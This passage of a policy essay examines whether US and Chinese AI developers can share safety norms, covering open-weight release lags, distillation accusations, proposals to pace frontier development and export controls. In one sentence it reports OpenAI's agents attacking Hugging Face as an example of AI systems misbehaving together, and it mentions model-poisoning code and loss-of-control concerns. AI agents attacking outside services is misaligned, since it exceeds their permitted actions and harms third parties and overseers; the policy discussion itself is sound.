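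One cautious open developer can't lengthen L by much. Suppose three developers could publish an open equivalent after five, six and eight months. If the fastest holds back for four extra months, L rises only from five to six, because the second developer then publishes first. All three would have to wait until the ninth month to give the public the full four extra months. An open developer that holds back therefore has the same problem as a closed one.

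The Chinese government could restrain most of the leading open developers at once. It has talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported on 8 July. Although its reasons were national security and control of valuable technology, such limits could still lengthen L, because a company can hardly publish weights for download while keeping them from foreigners.

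The Chinese government has also encouraged openness. In a speech at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source development and for AI to remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) had warned that official support, which had done much to help open models spread, might not continue.

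A ban seems unlikely while Chinese companies are winning customers abroad with open models. China Daily claims these models account for more than half of American companies' usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many developers' models. Restrictions on a few of the most capable models are easier to imagine, and DeepSeek's policy already describes how a company might apply them. Even then, developers outside China, including Mistral and OpenAI, could still publish weights under their own governments' rules.

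## Can developers in the United States and China hold each other to common norms?

American and Chinese developers have promised many of the same safety measures, but neither group has much power to punish the other for breaking a promise. Their governments have already restricted much of the business that either side could threaten to withdraw.

### Similar promises, few published results

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a set of AI Safety Commitments. They promised to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up internal bodies responsible for safety. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) found that the text closely resembles the pledge developers had made in Seoul seven months earlier, and sometimes uses the same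 words.

The Seoul signatories also promised to set limits in advance and to say what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese commitments focus instead on areas such as protecting data and infrastructure and taking precautions with open-source releases. A company could probably keep all the Chinese commitments without ever holding back a model. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to sign the stricter Seoul pledge at the summit, but more had joined by February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

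The Chinese commitments have strong state backing. A think tank under China's industry ministry announced them, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. In 2019 and 2020 the same alliance produced recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies may therefore keep their safety promises because they expect the ministry to turn them into law, rather than because they fear what other developers will do. If so, an American competitor has little influence over them.

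Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the seventeen have since released safety results, but the partial evidence is discouraging. In 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that DeepSeek had not joined a second round of commitments and that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul pledge. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute named five developers that had published or updated fuller safety frameworks, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek's December policy would have been a real advance, but the company took it offline.

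Outside testers have filled part of the gap. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI together published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, along with test results. In July 2026 Concordia launched a new version of its platform for monitoring such risks, and reported in *AI Safety in China* (2026) that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Because many Chinese models are open-weight, American critics can learn a good deal about how they behave even if the companies publish nothing, but they can't learn whether a company checked a model before releasing it.

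### The distillation dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. It alleged that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also condemned the practice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models.

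The public replies have come mainly from the Chinese government. Its Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

The two sides evidently don't share a norm against distilling a rival's model. But the ministry didn't defend opening accounts under false names in its reply. If the companies did that, they broke a rule against deceiving suppliers that businesses in both countries presumably recognise. Anthropic may therefore be right that they broke a norm, but the larger dispute is over whether companies may learn from each other's models at all. Both Anthropic and the American agencies are parties to that dispute, and no tribunal that both sides accept can examine their evidence.

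Anthropic can close the accounts, but this is a weak punishment. By its figures, each account held about 670 exchanges, so closing one would have deprived the companies of about 0.004 per cent of the total. The companies could then open another under a new name, like the woman who moved from one online support group to the next.

A technical trap might work better, since it doesn't depend on knowing who the copier is. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told an American commission on relations with China that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy Anthropic's product. Lohn also pointed out that China already bans American models and restricts purchases of American chips, which leaves American companies with little lawful business there to withdraw.

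A wider boycott would need help from bystanders, and many of them gain from dealing with the accused. American companies use Chinese open models because they are cheap and good. After reports that the models might be restricted, nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies publicly opposed restrictions, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Officials in Washington had talked of sanctions after Kimi K3 launched, but by September the government had taken no steps against Chinese open models and had exempted them from its framework for testing new models before release, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

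### The proposals to slow down

A slowdown is a harder test of common norms than distillation, because each developer would have to give up some of its own progress and trust its rivals to do the same.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

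Amodei signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and by mid-September it had nearly 1,400 signatories. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said it helps establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. This is a sensible aim if Bicchieri is right that people follow a norm only when they believe enough others accept it.

Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies had to slow down because AI was already speeding up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had shown in their attack on Hugging Face how badly a group of AI systems could misbehave. He proposed three steps:

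- Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking the difficulty of verifying them seriously.

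He had several levels of agreement with China in mind. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body. An even harder one would set a speed limit on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent.

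In the same essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted stronger measures against distillation.

His American rivals responded quickly. Sam Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Google's AI leadership also agreed within a day. But *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed a slowdown two days before the essay. President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

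Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* describes Anthropic and OpenAI as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, and both were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses how to provide that assurance. Leicht thinks the industry first has to agree on what counts as slowing down, which could mean limits on models' abilities, on computing power or on how much of that power goes into research. He also warns that if even one major developer refused, almost as much risk would remain as before, which would make this close to a weakest-link norm.

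On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Two months later, Amodei (2026) noted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. All six companies are American, so the accord can't create a common norm with Chinese developers, though it may make it easier to hold the American companies to their word.

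### Anthropic's own delay

At the end of November, Amodei followed up the September essay with five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still wanted China to cooperate on safety and still wanted to keep the export controls. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three chip bills that Amodei asked Congress to pass.

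This time Anthropic also slowed its own work. It postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the minimum it would accept for everyone, and the difference is a rough measure of how much it fears falling behind.

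The delay is a concrete action, but it is short. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. The delay may be most valuable as a signal to other developers. Altman said that OpenAI had also slowed its internal development and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, though outsiders can't easily check what either company says it gave up.

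### How Chinese officials and researchers replied

The Chinese government rejected the September essay within two days. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said all parties should work together on AI and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt its global governance. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead.

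Chinese experts gave a fuller answer at a forum in Hong Kong in December. Kanchwala (2026), in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relays their remarks from the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators shouldn't hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals.

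Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He said AI was a system engineers had built, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside steady innovation, and said developers should have to report incidents.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This is a problem for Gao's proposal, because a regulator can't restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can identify them in time.

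These views are closer to the American proposals than the word "reject" suggests. A system that rewrites its own goals is much like the systems that worry Amodei. Nick Reese, a former American security official, had made the same comparison with airlines in September. Gao disagrees mostly about when restrictions should begin. Gong's disagreement is more basic because he disputes who should decide, as Mistral did when it objected to the safety index.

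### Can Washington restrict China and bargain with it?

Amodei argues that American companies can safely slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei never explains which abilities this lead covers, or how a better model would turn into military domination. Even if one number can describe the lead, the lead is short. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the American frontier overall, which is less than the extra year or two of preparation that Amodei wrote could greatly reduce the risk.

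Amodei could get the extra time by lengthening the lead or by persuading China to slow down as well. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argued for the first option, through tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. It said these measures could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, about as much time as Amodei wants. But Lohn says Chinese companies have smuggled billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips. Lifland thinks reducing the risk enough would take many years of slowdown, far more than any likely lead, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

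Trying to lengthen the lead, though, may make an agreement less likely. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power. The honesty condition suggests why her question is hard to answer. If Washington withholds its best chips whether or not Chinese developers slow down, good standing does not get them those chips, and the controls give Beijing no reason to slow down.

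Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, suggest using trade restrictions as a threat to encourage a mutual deal. They think China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This also weakens Amodei's comparison with missile treaties, because those treaties allowed both sides to keep a deterrent, and a deal that locked in a large American lead might not.

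There is still a case for unconditional controls, because a longer lead would make the United States safer if an agreement broke down and make Chinese promises less risky to rely on. But Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. It is undecided whether the controls can ever become part of a bargain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

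### Culture, business or state conflict?

Cultural distance is the weakest explanation for the failure to agree. Companies in both countries signed similar promises, and experts in both worry about systems that escape human control. People in the same country often disagree more sharply than people across the two. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, dismissed the slowdown proposal as "regulatory capture", much as Chinese state media did.

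Developers in the two countries could still misunderstand each other if they define terms differently. Zilan Qian, a researcher cited by the Center for American Progress, found that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many ways. A Chinese developer might therefore honestly deny an incident that an American developer would report. The two sides could fix this by agreeing on a definition, as Gong proposed for AI accidents.

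Commercial rivalry explains more. Global Times points out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after news that Anthropic hoped to raise $100 billion by selling shares. It quotes Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, who argued that audits and safety tests would burden smaller competitors more than the leaders. Global Times is a state newspaper with its own reasons to discredit the proposal, but some American critics agree with part of its criticism. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set the pace.

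But OpenAI, Google and xAI compete with Anthropic at least as directly as DeepSeek does, and their leaders supported Amodei within a day. This suggests that fierce competitors can move towards a common norm if they think their government might hold all of them to it, although endorsing an essay is easy and doesn't prove that they would slow down. American and Chinese developers don't share a government that could hold them both to a norm.

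Conflict between the two states therefore seems the most important obstacle. China's ministries answered a chief executive's essay as if it were American policy, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Developers can't settle that conflict among themselves. Anthropic has no power to lift the export controls, and DeepSeek would probably need Beijing's permission to give American evaluators free access to its offices.

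The belief that the contest will soon be over makes common norms harder to maintain. A government that expects AI to settle the balance of power within two years has few future dealings to protect, like a diamond dealer about to retire. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for assuming that the next two years will decide everything. If the contest lasts for decades, both sides have more reason to build a reputation for keeping their word.

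Singer doesn't expect the Chinese government's refusal to be permanent, because he thinks it may change its mind as Chinese companies find evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models. The Communist Party also has a selfish reason to care, because an AI system from any country could threaten its rule by causing chaos across China.

### Channels between the governments

Governments could enforce norms between developers who can't punish each other, as medieval towns did between merchants. Lincoln's court fined a citizen who defaulted in London because the town wanted to keep trading there. The Chinese government could likewise discipline a Chinese developer whose carelessness caused harm in the United States, and the US government could do the same when an American developer harmed China, if each valued the trade it would otherwise lose. Bans and export controls leave less trade to lose.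 Withholding chips could still work like London's seizure of Lincoln merchants' goods if the United States released the chips once China had disciplined the developer, as London returned the goods once Lincoln had paid.

Open-weight models would make it hard to decide who should answer for the harm. If a criminal gang in a third country altered a Chinese model and used it to attack an American hospital, the Chinese government could deny responsibility. The two governments could then argue at length over who was responsible, as the merchants at St Ives argued over who came from Leicester.

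The two governments have at least begun to talk. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, they announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that the status of both was unclear in early December. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI when Shenzhen hosted a regional summit in November.

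China's state broadcaster published what many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. They were that the United States distinguish genuine security threats from competition and show that its rules bind its own companies, including through independent audits. American developers could meet much of the second condition anyway. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and the Center for American Progress notes that an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

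Verification is harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the computing used to train a model, and track AI chips to check compliance. The agreement is designed for governments that don't trust each other. Singer cautions that the science of verification is at an early stage, and that nobody yet knows what is technically possible.

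A norm of publishing research on how to keep AI under control would need much less enforcement. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries adopt one, and argues that the United States might benefit from publishing even if China didn't, because Chinese developers could use the results to make their open models safer. Developers would still have to decide which findings to share, since some of this research may also help a rival build a more capable model.
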